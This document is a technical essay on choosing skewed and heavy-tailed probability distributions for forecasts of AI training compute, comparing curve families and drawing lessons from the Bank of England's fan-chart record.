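The probability below the mode is 0.5/1.5, or one third. For the 10th percentile, the adjusted probability is 0.1 × 1.5 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.15, and a normal curve has 15% of its probability below −1.036 standard deviations. The 10th percentile is therefore 28 − 0.5 × 1.036 = 27.48. The median is above the mode, so its adjusted probability comes from the other formula and is 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 / (2 × 1.0) = 0.625. A normal curve has 62.5% of its probability below 0.319 standard deviations, so the median is 28 + 1.0 × 0.319 = 28.32. The same formula gives the 90th percentile.

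| | Base-10 logarithm | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 27.48 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Mode (on the log scale) | 28.00 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Median | 28.32 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Mean of the logarithm | 28.40 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 90th percentile | 29.44 | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |

The median is twice the supposed best guess of 10²⁸, which is the 33rd percentile. Someone who reads "10²⁸, with more uncertainty on the upside" will probably mistake 10²⁸ for the middle of the forecast. Like the lognormal, this distribution peaks at a lower value, 2.7 × 10²⁷, when measured in FLOP rather than in orders of magnitude. An expert who names a "most likely" value should therefore say which scale they were using.

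Here s₂ is twice s₁, but the 90th percentile is only 1.34 times as far from the median as the 10th is (1.12 against 0.84 orders of magnitude), because the median lies on the wide side of the peak. A second mistake is therefore to treat the ratio of the spreads as the ratio of these distances.

### Forecasts that the two-piece normal cannot match

That ratio of distances, the upper gap divided by the lower gap, depends only on s₂/s₁, and it rises slowly.

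| s₂/s₁ | Percentile at which the mode falls | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 40th | 1.20 |
| 2 | 33rd | 1.34 |
| 3 | 25th | 1.50 |
| 5 | 17th | 1.64 |
| 10 | 9th | 1.71 |
| Infinite | 0th | 1.77 |

To fit the curve to a stated 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, a forecaster can find s₂/s₁ from the ratio of the 50th-to-90th gap to the 10th-to-50th gap, scale both spreads together until the gaps are the right size, and then shift the curve so that its median matches the stated one.

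The last row is the half-normal distribution, the limit of the two-piece normal as s₁ shrinks to zero. Its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.126, 0.674 and 1.645 spreads above the mode. The gaps between them are 0.549 and 0.970, a ratio of 1.77, which is the upper limit for any two-piece normal.

The earlier forecast with a 10th percentile of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a median of 10²⁸ and a 90th percentile of 10²⁹ has a ratio of 1.91, which is above the limit, so a two-piece normal cannot match all three percentiles. The half-normal comes close. If it matches the median and the 90th percentile, its 10th percentile is 2.7 × 10²⁷ instead of 3 × 10²⁷. But it has a hard floor at 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the forecaster never stated and probably doesn't believe in.

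The ceiling on the ratio is higher for wider intervals, at 2.44 for a 95% interval. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12. On a log scale, the interval's upper side is 2.09 times as long as its lower side. If we treat the 12 hours as a median, a two-piece normal can match all three numbers, but only if its upper spread is nearly six times its lower one and its peak is at 6.8 hours. That would be a strange summary of the measurement, because the peak is far below METR's estimate.

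Galton's unscaled halves have no such limit. They meet at the median, so each gap is 1.28 times the spread on its side, and any three percentiles in increasing order will fit. However, the density has the step that Yule noticed, and for the forecast of 3 × 10²⁷, 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP it would fall by nearly half at the median. A forecaster who needs only rough probabilities for wide ranges may find that tolerable.

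The other limit is that the tails cannot be much heavier than a normal curve's, because each side is still half of a normal curve, only rescaled. Statisticians often measure tail weight by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal curve and larger for curves that produce more extreme values. For the two-piece normal it ranges only from 3 to 3.87, and the worked forecast has 3.18. Kurtosis and skewness both depend only on s₂/s₁, so a forecaster cannot combine mild skew with heavy tails, which was one of Pearson's objections.

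A two-piece normal could not match the kurtosis of Galton's last published data. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in the west of England guessed the dressed weight of an ox, and Galton analysed the 787 legible entries. The guesses were skewed, so he again suggested two normal halves, this time with the wider half below the middle. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, calculates that the kurtosis of the guesses was 6.01, well above the two-piece normal's range.

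### Changing the shape of the halves

The same construction works with any symmetric curve that has a single peak. Rossell and Rubio (2016), in *Tractable Bayesian Variable Selection*, stretch the curve's two sides by different amounts and rescale so that the halves meet. The probability on each side is still proportional to the spread on that side, but the tails depend on the curve chosen.

**The asymmetric Laplace** joins two exponential curves back to back. With scales a below the mode and b above it, the density is

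f(x) = exp(−|x − m| / a) / (a + b) below m, and exp(−|x − m| / b) / (a + b) above m.

It has a sharp point at the mode instead of a rounded top. The mean is m + b − a and the variance is a² + b². Some authors replace a and b with one overall scale and one asymmetry parameter, but the sign convention for the asymmetry varies. In Rossell and Rubio's formulas for this curve, a positive value means a longer *lower* side.

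This curve can fit the forecast that the two-piece normal could not. Above the mode, the probability of exceeding a value falls by the same factor with each equal step up. Here it falls from 50% at the median to 10% at the 90th percentile, a fivefold drop over one order of magnitude, so b = 1/ln 5 = 0.62. Matching the 10th percentile then requires a = 0.29 and a mode of 27.80.

An exponential tail in orders of magnitude is a power law in FLOP, and its average is finite only if b is below 1/ln 10, or 0.43 orders of magnitude. The b fitted here is too large, so the forecast implies infinite expected compute even though the forecaster's three percentiles were unremarkable. Anyone who uses the forecast to calculate expected electricity demand will have to impose an upper limit, and the answer will depend on the limit they choose.

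**The two-piece Student t** replaces the normal halves with halves of Student's t distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter ν, the degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, the probability of a value lying more than a distance x away shrinks in proportion to 1/x^ν, so with ν = 3, doubling the distance cuts the probability about eightfold. When ν is very large, the curve is practically normal. The ratio s₂/s₁ controls the skew, and ν separately controls the tail weight.

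The separation is incomplete, because both sides share the same ν. Far from the mode, the ratio of the upper tail's density to the lower tail's approaches (s₂/s₁)ᵛ⁺¹. If s₂ is twice s₁ and ν is 3, an outcome far above the mode is about 16 times as likely as one equally far below. In a two-piece normal, the same ratio grows without limit. The two-piece t therefore better suits a forecaster who sees a real chance of a collapse in AI investment, since the two-piece normal gives almost no probability to large surprises on its narrower side.

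In 2010 the financial econometricians Zhu and Galbraith published an asymmetric t distribution with one parameter for skew and separate degrees of freedom, ν, for each tail. Wallis fitted it to the ox guesses and found that about 66% of the fitted probability was below the mode, so the guesses skewed downwards. But ν was 4.97 in the lower tail and 2.73 in the upper one, so the upper tail was heavier. Most guesses were below the mode, but the most extreme ones tended to be above it. A curve with a single parameter for both skew and tails could not show this pattern. Wallis had 787 guesses to fit, though, and a forecaster cannot determine the distribution's five parameters from three percentiles.

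### Skewing without a join

The skew-normal, which Adelchi Azzalini introduced in 1985, has no join. Its density is

f(x) = (2/ω) φ(z) Φ(αz), with z = (x − ξ)/ω,

where φ is the standard normal density. One way to picture it is to draw values from a normal curve centred on ξ and reflect some of them to the other side. If α is positive, values below the centre are the ones most likely to move. The larger α is, the more thorough the sorting, and in the limit every value ends up above the centre, which gives the half-normal again. The skew-normal therefore ends at the same ratio of 1.77.

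The skew-normal's parameters are hard to interpret. Unless α is zero, ξ is not the mode, median or mean, and ω is not the standard deviation. α also doesn't translate simply into lopsidedness. For example, at α = 1 the upper gap is only 6% longer than the lower one. The two-piece normal is easier for a forecaster who wants to state a view directly, because each of its parameters has a plain meaning.

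The skew-normal has a theoretical justification, which Edgeworth found missing in the two-piece curve. The smaller of two independent normal quantities with the same median and spread follows a skew-normal with α = −1 exactly. If power and chips set independent, normally distributed caps on the log of training compute, with equal medians and spreads, the lower cap would have this distribution. The skew is slight, which suggests that having two similar limits does not by itself justify a very lopsided forecast.

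The skew-normal's two tails also shrink at different rates. The long side falls off like a normal curve with spread ω, and the short side falls off faster, like one with spread ω/√(1 + α²). The skew-t applies the same skewing method to Student's t, with ν as a fourth parameter, so both of its tails shrink at the same power-law rate, as in the two-piece t.

| Family | Skew | Tail weight | Upper gap ÷ lower gap, most lopsided case |
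|---|---|---|---|
| Two-piece normal | Ratio of the spreads | Fixed (normal) | 1.77 |
| Skew-normal | α | Fixed (normal) | 1.77 |
| Asymmetric Laplace | Ratio of the scales | Fixed (exponential) | 2.74 |
| Two-piece t | Ratio of the spreads | ν, shared | 2.53 if ν = 3 |
| Skew-t | α | ν, shared | 2.53 if ν = 3 |
| Asymmetric t | One parameter | One ν per side | 2.53 if the upper ν = 3 |

If a forecaster applies any of the t distributions to the logarithm of compute, the mean in FLOP is infinite for any value of ν. None of the cases in the table could reproduce Lifland's forecast for automated programmers if fitted to calendar dates, because the forecast's upper gap is about 16 times its lower gap.

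### What happened when a central bank forecast the skew

These curves have had their longest practical trial in economics. Before February 1996, the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a central line with a band that was equally wide above and below it. Britton, Fisher and Whitley explain in *The Inflation Report projections* that readers concentrated on the line and mistook the band for the limits of what was possible. The Bank replaced this chart with a fan chart, whose shaded bands widen into the future and together cover 90% of the probability. A vertical slice through the fan at any date represents a two-piece normal.

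The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee set the mode, the spread and the skew. The mode was its most likely path for inflation. The committee based the spread on the forecast errors of the previous ten years, and adjusted it if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past. For the skew, staff took each risk that seemed unbalanced, ran an economic model with a plausible alternative assumption, and multiplied the effect on inflation by a probability that the committee chose. The sum of these weighted effects became the difference between the mean and the mode. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and their members received windfalls. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of the money at first, and thought they were much more likely to exceed that amount than to fall short of it.

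The same recipe works for compute. If a forecast has a mode of 28 and a standard deviation of 0.77 orders of magnitude, and there is a 40% chance of a development that would add one order of magnitude, the mean is 0.4 above the mode. Multiplying 0.4 by √(π/2) gives a difference of 0.5 between the two spreads. The variance formula then gives s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 1.0, as in the earlier worked forecast.

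The recipe also loses information about the shape of the distribution. A 10% chance of adding four orders of magnitude contributes the same 0.4, but it implies a separate hump far above the mode rather than a gentle stretch of the curve's upper side. Britton and colleagues recognised that two distinct scenarios might require a curve with two humps, and they left the committee free to use one.

Economists objected early on to the choice of the mode as the central projection. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, pointed out that this choice implies that a small error is as bad as a large one. The mode also understated average inflation when risks were on the upside.

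It was harder to tell whether the skews contained any information. Wallis's first evaluation of the record, *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, found that the fans widened too quickly and that the Bank had overestimated the risk of high inflation. In 2005, Mitchell and Hall compared the one-year-ahead forecasts with symmetric versions and could not show that either was more accurate.

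Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2011), in *How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?*, ran the most direct test, on the Bank's forecasts from 1998 to 2010. They measured each skew as the difference between mean and mode in standard deviations, and compared it with how far inflation then missed the mode. If the skews were right, an extra 0.1 of skew should go with an extra 0.1 of error on average, a slope of 1. The estimated slopes for the current quarter and the next three were −0.45, 0.05, 0.13 and −0.10. At four and five quarters ahead they were −0.52 and −1.02, so inflation tended to miss on the opposite side from the Bank's warning. They could reject a slope of 1 at every horizon except the longest, eight quarters, where the estimate was 0.71. Even at that horizon, the Bank got the direction right only half the time.

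*How informative are macroeconomic risk forecasts?* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2008), an earlier version of the study, concluded that users who care about squared errors would have done better to ignore the skew and use the Bank's mode rather than its mean.

A central bank can make its own forecasts wrong by raising interest rates to prevent the inflation it fears. But interest rates affect inflation only after a delay, so this can't explain the poor results for the current quarter and the next.

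Small samples are a better excuse, because small skews are hard to detect among much larger errors. The largest skews that the Bank and its Swedish counterpart, the Riksbank, published were about 0.5 standard deviations, while actual errors ranged from −2.8 to 4.7. If a typical skew is 0.2 standard deviations, it takes roughly 100 independent forecasts to distinguish perfect skew judgements from worthless ones. The Bank had at most 50 forecasts at each horizon, and these covered overlapping periods, so they were not independent. The Riksbank had 27, and its results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

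Doubling one spread is enough to give the worked compute forecast a skew of 0.52 standard deviations, as large as the largest skew in either bank's record. AI forecasters also have far fewer past outcomes to check such a skew against than the banks do. They can best defend it by deriving it from something other than a committee's sentiment, such as a calculation of supply limits.

Skews estimated from data have a somewhat better record. *Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2010) fitted two-piece normals to US inflation using the preceding forecasts and outcomes. Its example for early 2008 has a mode of 1.9%, a lower spread of 0.59 points and an upper spread of 3.27, which puts the median at 3.67%. Actual inflation was 4.66%, near the 66th percentile. That is only one forecast, but *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) made a wider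 comparison between the Bank's fans and percentiles of UK inflation and growth estimated directly from economic data. The fans for inflation were fairly well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as they should, and those for growth were less so. The data-based percentiles did better on some measures, especially in the tails.

The Bank was still using the skew in November 2022, to express the risk that domestic inflation would persist. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Dave Ramsden speaking that month of a "historically large skew" on the inflation fan chart.

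Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it abolish its fan charts. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), he judged that the charts had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't communicate more directly. He preferred a written account of the risks, the record of past errors, and alternative scenarios. The Bank committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

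Reuters (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Bank responded to the uncertainty of the Iran war by publishing three scenarios instead of a single forecast. Committee member Taylor called this unusual in the speech *Central reservations*. The only recent precedent was May 2020, when one "illustrative scenario" replaced the central projection and the fan chart. Scenarios let the Bank explain what might go wrong, but without probabilities nobody can later check whether it was right about the direction in which the risks were skewed.

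The Bank's own researchers have since defended the chart as a means of communication. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, tested fan charts against dot plots, box plots, speedometers and plain ranges, on both experts and the general public. People understood fan charts well, and no other format conveyed both the expected outcome and the uncertainty as well. This answers Bernanke's complaint about usefulness to readers but doesn't address the evidence that the skews were uninformative, since people can understand a chart even when the judgement behind it is bad.

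### A test with plentiful data

The faults in the Bank's record could come from poor judgement about the skew, a poor choice of curve, or both. A recent experiment tests the choice of curve separately. Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions*, generated artificial forecast errors from known distributions and trained neural networks to recover the distribution from the errors. The spread and the skew changed with the input, so the networks had to learn how both varied. The researchers used 100 networks for each case and gave each one 10,000 errors.

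The networks recovered the parameters well when they fitted the same family that the errors came from, either a two-piece normal or an asymmetric Laplace. Their 50% ranges were almost indistinguishable from the true ones, and their 95% ranges were slightly less accurate.

Bandy and colleagues then drew the errors from a gamma distribution, which is skewed and bounded on one side, while the networks still fitted the two-piece normal or the asymmetric Laplace. The 50% ranges again matched the truth closely, but the 95% ranges tended to be too narrow with both fitted distributions. The overall scores did not reveal this problem in the tails and hardly differed, at 0.219 for the two-piece normal and 0.215 for the asymmetric Laplace (lower is better).

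The same team found similar results with real data. They fitted both families to a year of errors in one-hour temperature forecasts for Denver's airport, then tested them on the following six months. On a standard score for probability forecasts, measured in degrees Celsius (lower is better), the two-piece normal scored 0.832 and the asymmetric Laplace 0.831. Two methods that assume no particular family scored 0.833 and 0.831, and the forecast with no distribution scored 1.154. Any of the four methods therefore improved the score by more than a quarter, and the choice among them changed it by less than half a per cent.

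Average scores mostly reflect the middle of a distribution, where nearly all outcomes fall and all of these curves look alike. In the gamma experiment, using the wrong family gave the wrong 95% range even with far more data than any AI forecaster will have.

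## How far can distributions differ in the tail when they share the same percentiles?

The two-piece forecast for the largest training run of early 2028 has a 10th percentile of 27.48, a median of 28.32 and a 90th percentile of 29.44, in base-10 logarithms of FLOP. Many other distributions have the same three percentiles, so they also give a 10% chance of more than 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But among the distributions compared below, the chance of a run larger than 10³¹ FLOP ranges from 1 in 560 to 1 in 20.

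### How fast the upper tail falls

The table compares distribution families beyond the 90th percentile. To make the comparison fair, every family has a median of 1 and a 90th percentile of 3.32, in any unit. With these values, the gamma distribution is an exponential distribution.

| Family | For large x, the chance of exceeding x shrinks like | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
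| Normal | exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) / x | 0.00003% | Practically 0 |
| Gamma | xᵏ⁻¹ exp(−x/θ) | 0.10% | Practically 0 |
| Lognormal | exp(−(ln x − μ)²/2s²) / ln x | 0.70% | 0.00004% |
| Log-logistic | 1/xᵇ | 1.5% | 0.022% |
| Pareto | 1/xᵃ | 2.3% | 0.10% |
| Log-t, ν = 3 | 1/(ln x)ᵛ | 2.6% | 0.41% |

Here μ sets the centre; σ, s and θ set the spread; and k, a, b and ν set the shape. The logarithm of a log-logistic quantity follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with exponential tails. The logarithm of a log-t quantity follows Student's t.

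At ten times the median, the probabilities from the last four families differ by less than a factor of four. At a hundred times the median, the log-t gives a probability about 9,000 times that of the lognormal. The log-logistic and the Pareto are both power laws in the far tail, so the one with the smaller exponent has the heavier tail. Here that is the Pareto, which has an exponent of 1.34 when fitted to the two percentiles, compared with 1.83 for the log-logistic.

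*Tails and probabilities for extreme outliers* (2018) measures the tails of symmetric distributions by the probability that a value falls more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. Shifting or stretching a distribution does not change this probability. It is 0.0001% for the normal, 0.046% for the logistic, 0.64% for Student's t with ν = 3 and 4.5% for the Cauchy, which is Student's t with ν = 1.

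The lognormal is heavy-tailed under the definition used so far, but only borderline. In 1979, Emanuel Parzen proposed classifying distributions by an exponent that describes how quickly their density falls as the percentile approaches the 100th. *Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* (2010) builds on this classification. The lognormal has the same exponent as the exponential distribution, and only power laws have a higher one.

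### When the average becomes infinite

A power-law tail with exponent a has a finite mean only if a is greater than 1, and a finite variance only if a is greater than 2. *Forecasting* (2020) gives the general rule that the average of Xᵖ exists only if the tail exponent exceeds p, and describes ordinary forecasting as workable when the exponent is above 2.5. Neither power law in the table has an exponent above 2.5, although their percentiles look unremarkable.

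The problem is worse for compute, because forecasters usually fit their curves to its logarithm. Expected compute in FLOP is finite only if the probability of exceeding a given amount falls by more than a factor of ten each time that amount grows tenfold.

| Curve fitted to log₁₀ FLOP | Expected compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Normal or two-piece normal | Finite |
| Gamma or logistic | Finite only if the scale is below 0.43 orders of magnitude |
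| Lognormal, log-logistic, Pareto, Student t or log-t | Infinite |

The two-piece forecast has a mean of 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about nine times its median. For the curves with an infinite mean, any finite average depends on where one cuts off the tail, as it did for the asymmetric Laplace.

### Doubt about the spread

Forecasters can use a normal curve if they are sure of its spread, but they usually estimate the spread from a few past errors or guess it. Allowing for this uncertainty makes the tails heavier.

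Suppose a forecast of log compute is normal and centred on 10²⁸ FLOP, with a standard deviation that is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 orders of magnitude. This mixture gives a 0.66% chance of exceeding 10³⁰ FLOP, while a single normal curve with the same variance (a standard deviation of 0.67) gives 0.14%. The mixture's chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP is 55 times the single curve's. But its chance of landing more than 0.67 orders of magnitude above the centre is lower, at 12% against 16%. Compared with the single curve, the mixture puts more probability near the centre and in the far tails, and less in between.

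Averaging over every possible spread, rather than just two, can produce a Student t exactly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a version of this result for technology costs. They treated the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with a steady drift, and tested forecasts on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. If a forecaster estimates the drift and the yearly spread K from the last m yearly changes, the error E after τ years satisfies

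E / (K√A) ~ Student t with m − 1 degrees of freedom, where A = τ + τ²/m.

The τ term in A comes from new shocks accumulating each year, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The τ²/m term is the larger one in long forecasts. If the forecaster knew the true spread, the right-hand side would be a standard normal distribution.

For a three-year compute forecast based on five yearly changes with an estimated spread of 0.2 orders of magnitude, the formula gives A = 3 + 9/5 = 4.8. The scale of the error is then 0.2 × √4.8 = 0.44 orders of magnitude. A normal curve with that scale gives a 0.03% chance of overshooting the central forecast by 1.5 orders of magnitude or more. The correct curve, a Student t with four degrees of freedom, gives 1.3%, over 40 times as much. The two curves would be much closer with a few dozen yearly changes, but frontier AI does not have that many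 comparable years.

Farmer and Lafond also looked for heavy tails beyond those that come from estimating the spread, and found little evidence of them. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to ruin the forecasts. This is a reason to be cautious about giving compute a heavier tail, though the data cover costs rather than compute, and mostly products that improved far more slowly. Technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year. In natural logarithms, the yearly spread was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A forecaster who used a slow-improving technology's spread for a fast-improving one would therefore make the tails too thin.

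The estimate of the spread has an error, and so does the estimate of that error. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, follow this chain and conclude that a forecast should have fatter tails than the past data behind it. If the spread could be 30% higher or 30% lower, the average variance rises by 0.3², or 9%. Ten such layers of error would multiply the variance by 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, and infinitely many would make it infinite. The variance stays finite if each layer's error is sufficiently smaller than the one before.

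A forecaster cannot determine from data how many layers of doubt about the spread to include. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) accepts stopping at some layer, provided the forecaster openly states that this is an assumption. For an AI forecast, one layer is easy to justify because there are so few past errors from which to estimate the spread, but further layers are harder to defend with numbers.

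### Mixing scenarios

Doubt about the centre of a forecast can also produce a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that trends continue, with log₁₀ compute centred on 28 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a 5% chance that investment surges, with a centre of 29.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP is then 0.15%. Almost all of it comes from the surge scenario, because 10³¹ is six standard deviations above the centre of the other scenario.

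The mixture makes the tail easy to discuss because the probability of passing 10³¹ is the 5% probability of a surge times the 3% chance that a surge would carry compute that far. Someone who disagrees can say which of the two numbers is wrong, which is much harder to do with a value of ν. But the mixture covers only scenarios that the forecaster has thought of. Beyond the most extreme of them, its tail eventually falls as fast as that of its widest normal component.

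### Building a curve from its percentiles

With most families of distributions, a forecaster has to search for parameters that reproduce the stated percentiles, and a family with too few parameters may never reproduce them all. A quantile-parameterised distribution takes the percentiles themselves as its parameters. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) reviews the main ones. Each is defined by its quantile function, which takes a probability u and returns the value that the uncertain quantity has probability u of falling below.

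One of the earliest is the Myerson distribution, which the economist Roger Myerson proposed in 2005. It needs a median and two percentiles equally far from the 50th, such as the 10th and 90th. For the compute forecast, the gap between the lower percentile and the median is 28.32 − 27.48 = 0.84, and the gap between the median and the upper percentile is 29.44 − 28.32 = 1.12. The ratio of the upper gap to the lower gap, β, is 1.333.

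Next, convert the probability u into a number of steps from the median:

κ = Φ⁻¹(u) / Φ⁻¹(0.9).

The 10th percentile is at κ = −1, the median at 0 and the 90th percentile at 1. The value at u is then

x = 28.32 + 1.12 × (βᵏ − 1) / (β − 1), with κ as the exponent of β.

If β is 1, the formula reduces to a normal curve. Otherwise, each step is β times as long as the one below it, so the skew in the forecaster's own percentiles continues into the tail. The step from the 10th percentile to the median is 0.84 orders of magnitude, the step from the median to the 90th is 1.12, and the next is 1.49, reaching 30.93 at the 99.5th percentile.

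We can find the chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP by setting x to 31 and solving for κ. This requires β^κ = 1 + 2.68 × 0.333/1.12 = 1.80, so κ = ln 1.80 / ln 1.333 = 2.04. That is 2.04 × 1.28 = 2.61 standard deviations above the mean of the normal curve, which leaves a 0.45% chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP. The two-piece normal through the same points gives 0.18%.

The steps also shrink as they go down, and their lengths add up to a finite total, so the curve has a floor at 28.32 − 1.12/0.333 = 24.96, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, which the forecaster never stated. The floor is harmless here because GPT-6 Astra used nearly a hundred times as much compute. No two-piece normal can match the earlier forecast of 3 × 10²⁷, 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP. The Myerson curve fits it exactly but puts the floor at 8 × 10²⁶, which rules out any outcome more than slightly below today's largest model. If the lower gap is the longer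 one, the curve has an unstated ceiling instead. Perepolkin and colleagues point out that somebody needs to tell the expert about these implied bounds.

### Changing the tail of a Myerson curve

The normal curve enters the Myerson formula only through κ, so another symmetric curve can replace it. This changes the tails but leaves the three percentiles unchanged.

The logistic version uses the logarithm of the odds, ln(u/(1 − u)), divided by its value at the 90th percentile, ln 9. Reaching 10³¹ FLOP still takes 2.04 steps, but each step multiplies the odds of falling below that point by 9. The odds of falling below 10³¹ are 9^2.04, or 88 to 1, so the chance of exceeding it is 1.1%. A version based on the hyperbolic secant, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the logistic, gives 1.5%.

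The Cauchy version puts 5.0% of the probability above 10³¹ FLOP, which is half of the forecast's top tenth. Its 99th percentile is 10⁹⁰·⁷ FLOP, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and that is enough reason by itself to reject it for compute. Perepolkin and colleagues also advise against it because its density has an odd spike next to the floor.

### Johnson-based curves and the metalog

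In 2017, Hadlock and Bickel, in *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions*, introduced a curve that takes the same three percentiles but makes the forecaster state the bounds. With a floor of zero FLOP, the upward-skewed forecast becomes

log₁₀ C = 27.48 + 1.398 × sinh(asinh(0.469z) + 0.570),

where z is Φ⁻¹(u), sinh is the hyperbolic sine and asinh its inverse. The three constants after 27.48 follow from the gaps between the percentiles. Near the middle, the function bends a normal curve to create the skew. Far above the median it straightens out, and each further standard deviation adds about 1.16 orders of magnitude.

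The upper tail is therefore lognormal, and the chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP is only 0.26%. A later article by the same researchers, *The Generalized Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distribution System*, describes the lognormal tail as a limitation of these curves. It replaces the normal curve inside the formula with heavier-tailed ones and adds a separate tail parameter, so forecasters can make the tail heavier without changing the middle of the distribution.

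The metalog, which Tom Keelin published in 2016, starts from the logistic curve and adds terms until it fits. Khokhlov (2021), in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*, sets out its quantile function. With L for ln(u/(1 − u)), the first four terms are

x = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(u − 0.5)L + a₄(u − 0.5).

The first term is the median, the second sets the spread, the third sets the skew, and the fourth mainly adjusts the tail weight. The formula is linear in these coefficients, so they can be found from percentiles with simple algebra. The three compute percentiles give a₁ = 28.32, a₂ = 0.446 and a₃ = 0.159, which imply a 0.60% chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP.

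Perepolkin and colleagues found that, of the curves they reviewed, only the metalog accepts more than three percentiles or percentiles placed unevenly around the median. A metalog with 10 to 15 terms can approximate almost any shape.

But a metalog can be invalid. Its quantile function must rise with u, since the 20th percentile cannot be below the 10th, and the formula does not guarantee this. With three terms, the curve is valid if a₂ is positive and a₃ is between about −1.67 and 1.67 times a₂. For a forecast with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, neither the gap below the median nor the gap above it may be more than five times the other. Lifland's forecast for automated programmers has gaps in a ratio of about 16, so a three-term metalog fitted to its calendar dates is invalid. It would put the 1st percentile in 2033, three years after the median.

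With more terms, the conditions become complicated, and users have to check the curve numerically. *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution/Ttail constraints*, a documentation page for the modelling software Analytica, describes tails that reverse direction as a common problem when the metalog is fitted by ordinary least squares. Analytica constrains the fit to prevent this, but the curve may then no longer pass through every stated percentile.

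### The chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP

The table puts these results side by side, together with a two-piece t that has three degrees of freedom.

| Curve through 27.48, 28.32 and 29.44 | 99th percentile (log₁₀ FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP | Expected compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-piece normal | 30.43 | 0.18% | Finite |
| Johnson-based, floor at zero FLOP | 30.50 | 0.26% | Finite |
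| Myerson | 30.62 | 0.45% | Infinite |
| Metalog, three terms | 30.73 | 0.60% | Infinite |
| Myerson, logistic version | 31.09 | 1.1% | Infinite |
| Myerson, hyperbolic secant version | 31.39 | 1.5% | Infinite |
| Two-piece t, ν = 3 | 31.58 | 1.6% | Infinite |
| Myerson, Cauchy version | 90.7 | 5.0% | Infinite |

The highest probability is 28 times the lowest. Without the Cauchy version, which few people would defend, the range is still ninefold.

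Perepolkin and colleagues describe the differences between such curves as "slight variations in shape", which is fair in the middle of the forecast. All the curves except the Cauchy version put the 75th percentile between 6.5 × 10²⁸ and 7.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and no forecaster could say which value in that range was closest to their beliefs. A chart of the curves would also show little difference, because they differ mostly where the density is too low to see.

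Distributions that share the same percentiles can differ in the size of their extreme outcomes as well as the probability. Khokhlov derives the metalog's average beyond any chosen percentile, a measure that banks use for their worst losses. For the compute forecast, the metalog's average logarithm within the top 1% of outcomes is 31.26, half an order of magnitude higher than the two-piece normal's 30.76.

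### Asking for a 99th percentile

Asking the forecaster for one more percentile can rule out some of these curves. If the answer for the 99th percentile is about 30.5, the two-piece normal and the Johnson-based curve both fit well. If it is near 31, the logistic version fits better. Perepolkin and colleagues recommend listing the families in order of tail weight, asking for a value further into the tail, and moving to a heavier family if the answer is more extreme than the current curve implies.

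Their ordering relies on a measure of tail weight that uses only the octiles, the percentiles at multiples of 12.5. The highest octile is the 87.5th percentile, so the measure is only a rough guide to the 99th. It is safer to compare the expert's answer directly with the 99th percentiles in the table.

A four-term metalog can also fit an extra percentile directly. If the forecaster gives 31.0 as the 99th percentile, every family that matches it gives a 1% chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP, and the remaining disagreement is mainly further out. In the metalog, a₂ becomes 0.589 and a₄ becomes −0.784, while the other two coefficients don't change. The chance of exceeding 10³² FLOP is then 0.23%, compared with 0.09% under the three-term metalog. With the same three inner percentiles, a four-term metalog is valid only if the 99th lies between about 30.0 and 33.0, so a very cautious expert could still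 give a 99th percentile that it cannot fit.

How much the extra question helps depends on whether people can answer it. The two-piece normal and the logistic version have 99th percentiles of 2.7 × 10³⁰ and 1.2 × 10³¹ FLOP. To tell them apart, an expert would have to judge a one-in-a-hundred outcome to within a factor of about two, and most experts have never had a hundred comparable forecasts resolve. The question is more useful for ruling out absurd distributions such as the Cauchy version, which people would reject if they saw its 99th percentile.

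### Why the score hardly notices

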